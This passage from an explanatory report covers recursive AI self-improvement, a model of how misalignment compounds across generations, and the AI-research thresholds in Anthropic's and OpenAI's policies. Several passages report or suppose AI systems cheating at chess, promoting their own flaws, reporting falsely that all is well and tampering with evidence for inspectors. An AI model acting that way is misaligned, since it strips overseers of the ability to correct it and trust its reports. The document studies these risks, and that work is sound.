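In Dubiński and colleagues' chess experiment, the teacher model tried to cheat in every game and the student model in 58.3% of games. If each generation kept half of its teacher's tendency to cheat and nothing else reinforced it, the tendency would fade to about 3% of its original level after five generations.

Today's models occasionally act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic warns that these failures could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

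Which of these happens depends on how much of a flaw each generation passes on and how many new flaws appear. Suppose that every new model misbehaves in 1% of its work because of faults in its own training, in addition to any misbehaviour it inherits:

| Generation | Inherits half its predecessor's rate | Inherits the full rate | Inherits 1.5 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
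| 3 | 1.75% | 3% | 4.75% |
| 5 | 1.94% | 5% | 13.2% |
| 8 | 1.99% | 8% | 49.3% |

Misbehaviour never exceeds 2% in the first case, but in the last it looks minor for several generations and then affects half of the work. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* uses a more detailed model of this kind, in which cooperative and uncooperative AI systems each produce more systems like themselves, and cooperative ones sometimes produce uncooperative ones by mistake.

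Nobody has measured the inheritance rate for serious misalignment, but a flaw can grow stronger from one version to the next in at least two ways. A model might promote it deliberately, as Agent-4 does, or the flaw might distort the data or judgements that train the next version, as happened to the model that trained on its own verdicts. Testing and retraining lower the rate, but if they remove only the visible misbehaviour, as OpenBrain's fixes do, the remaining flaws will be the hardest to find.

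Anthropic also describes a more hopeful possibility. If the models that take over the research are well enough aligned and have good enough judgement, they might find solutions to the alignment problem that people have missed. If they can't, they might be wise enough to stop development. Such a halt would closely resemble the one Salib predicts, except that the models would be protecting people's goals as well as their own.

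Greater intelligence alone wouldn't make an AI fix its flaws in the ways people want. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to change itself probably will, but not necessarily in ways people would like. An AI corrects what it regards as a flaw, and in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4 regards OpenBrain's rules as one. A misaligned model might also report that all is well. Anthropic concedes that people may fail to build the tools needed to tell whether alignment is improving or getting worse.

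## Limits companies and lawmakers have set on the loop

A developer that can't be sure its next model will share the last one's goals could slow down, or check each model more thoroughly before letting it take over the research. Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined a level of AI-driven progress that calls for extra safeguards, and some members of the US Congress want the government to be able to limit the pace of that progress. Anthropic's rule has been tested most thoroughly, because the company announced in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold.

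### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is a set of models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

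1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate.
2. Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in an ordinary year and methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three years' worth of ordinary software progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, a threefold speedup, which is the top of the range Cotra used to estimate labour uplift.

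The comparison with the earlier rate is also stricter than one with a simple average. To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If capability normally rose by 10 points a year but once rose by 14 a year over three generations, the threshold would be 28 points a year, not 20.

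In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that a large AI speedup in research doesn't count if the overall pace of progress stays level because the remaining problems are harder. The company wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". The choice makes sense for spotting an explosion but is less suited to the risk of losing control. That risk depends on how much of the research AI does, so it could grow while the pace stays the same.

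### What Anthropic has to do at the threshold

Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes. It will publish its progress in risk reports, with at least one independent reviewer.

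According to a footnote, these plans summarise commitments made elsewhere and add nothing to them. Several come from Anthropic's safety roadmap, which the company describes as a set of public goals and not "hard commitments". Reaching the threshold therefore changes less than one might expect, and none of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong case that even a hostile government couldn't steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them, that its own chief executive couldn't misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

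It does promise to delay development in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold:

| Position of competitors | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
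| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can show that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Some are close and can't show this | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and covers the case people worry about most, a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it has not committed to doing so.

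The policy used to be stricter. Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to stop training if its models reached a set threshold and it couldn't be certain they would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old pledge was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, notes. Anthropic has since revised its definition of the automated-research threshold twice, in April and July.

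### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic believed the threshold had not yet been met but was less confident of this than before. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2".

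METR read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

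METR's overall estimate of the speedup, published the same day as the review, was about 2, the same as the threshold, but its plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 was too wide to show whether the threshold had been reached. The cause was also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had started the acceleration in 2025, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining it.

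The company's position then changed within two weeks, mostly in the documents for its stock-market listing:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.
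- On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's pace. Using forecasts is also sensible, because benchmarks measure finished models, and by the time an acceleration appears in the scores, the faster research is months old. But outsiders can't check this forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it removed forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment.

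The announcement's consequences are also unclear. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model, but it hasn't identified any current model as highly capable. Its next report is due by February 2027.

The 2 November filing included a more direct limit on the loop. Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), it was considering changing its policies to preserve human control. Such a rule would not depend on measuring the pace of progress, but it would need a definition of substantial oversight. A person who approves thousands of changes a day without understanding them might satisfy a loose definition.

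### OpenAI's higher threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI self-improvement as one of three categories of severe risk. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security in place.

OpenAI's "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had decided which safeguards were adequate.

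OpenAI's rule thus has a much more serious consequence than Anthropic's, but triggering it by the measure of pace takes a fivefold speedup. The two levels might be close together in time. In the fast case of the growth model, where *r* is 2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, the third doubling is twice as fast as the first and the sixth is more than five times as fast. Less than seven months separate them. After that, the model's growth becomes infinite in under four months, so a test that needs several months of evidence could come too late. The rule's other trigger, a superhuman researcher, is meant to give an earlier warning.

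Like Anthropic, OpenAI took competition into account. If another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, provided it said so publicly and didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI has also said that fast recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, but this opinion doesn't commit it to any limit.

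### The dispute over pausing alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument against pausing alone is weaker when a company has a large lead. A company six months ahead could pause for three months and still be ahead, while a company two weeks ahead would soon fall behind. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did. A pause might also influence governments, which would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up revenue because it was alarmed by its own evidence.

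On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the pledge the company dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want AI development to go faster, so they presumably object more to the inconsistency than to the speed.

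Anthropic's filing gives the accusation some support. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic would reply that this is why it can't stop alone. The two sides largely agree that Anthropic is in a race, but disagree about whether its participation makes the outcome safer. That depends on what the other companies would do without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

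### Why a joint slowdown is hard to verify

Anthropic supports a joint slowdown if other developers take part and everyone can verify it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company regardless of what other developers do, but wants the other measures to apply across the industry.

Physical things are the easiest to verify. Large data centres show up in satellite pictures and electricity use, and inspectors can count chips. But the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, run experiments or train a successor, and these uses look alike from outside. A company that had promised to stop AI-run research could continue it on machines it claimed were serving customers.

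Limiting the compute used for training wouldn't stop improvements in software. In Anthropic's example of a year of doubled progress, methods become 27 times as efficient. If a treaty froze training compute and software kept improving at that rate, progress would still be one and a half times as fast as in an ordinary year, which brings a 9-fold gain (9^1.5 = 27). Software progress would probably slow too if the freeze also covered experiments, but inspectors would have to find those experiments, and some are tiny. One run of ELITE, which rewrote a coding agent, cost $8.

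Inspectors could instead measure how fast models improve, but METR's estimate spanned a wide range even with Anthropic's cooperation. A company trying to hide something could leave its best model untested. It might also let AI systems prepare the evidence, and inspectors would then have to trust the systems they were inspecting.

The logs that Anthropic plans to keep would help, because they should record which models ran which experiments. Outside inspectors would need access to the logs and a way to confirm that nothing was missing before they could rely on them. The inspectors would also see the trade secrets that Anthropic removed from METR's report, so rival companies would have to trust the inspectors as well as one another.

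### What is legally binding

As of December 2026, none of these measures legally limits how fast a company may improve its AI. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and the company's board can change it after consulting the trust that oversees the company's mission. OpenAI also set its own framework, and the Center for AI Safety's statement is not binding.

The law regulates some of what the companies say. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document. US securities law makes a company liable for materially misleading statements to investors when it sells shares. Anthropic therefore has a legal reason to be accurate about having met the threshold, but the law doesn't require it to slow down as a result.

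The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such limits matter because a developer that is banned from releasing a model can still use it to build the next one. They would be simpler to apply than Anthropic's threshold in one respect, since the government wouldn't have to show that AI had caused the acceleration. But the government would still have to choose a measure of capability, and companies would have a reason to score badly on it.

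The draft is not yet law, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.
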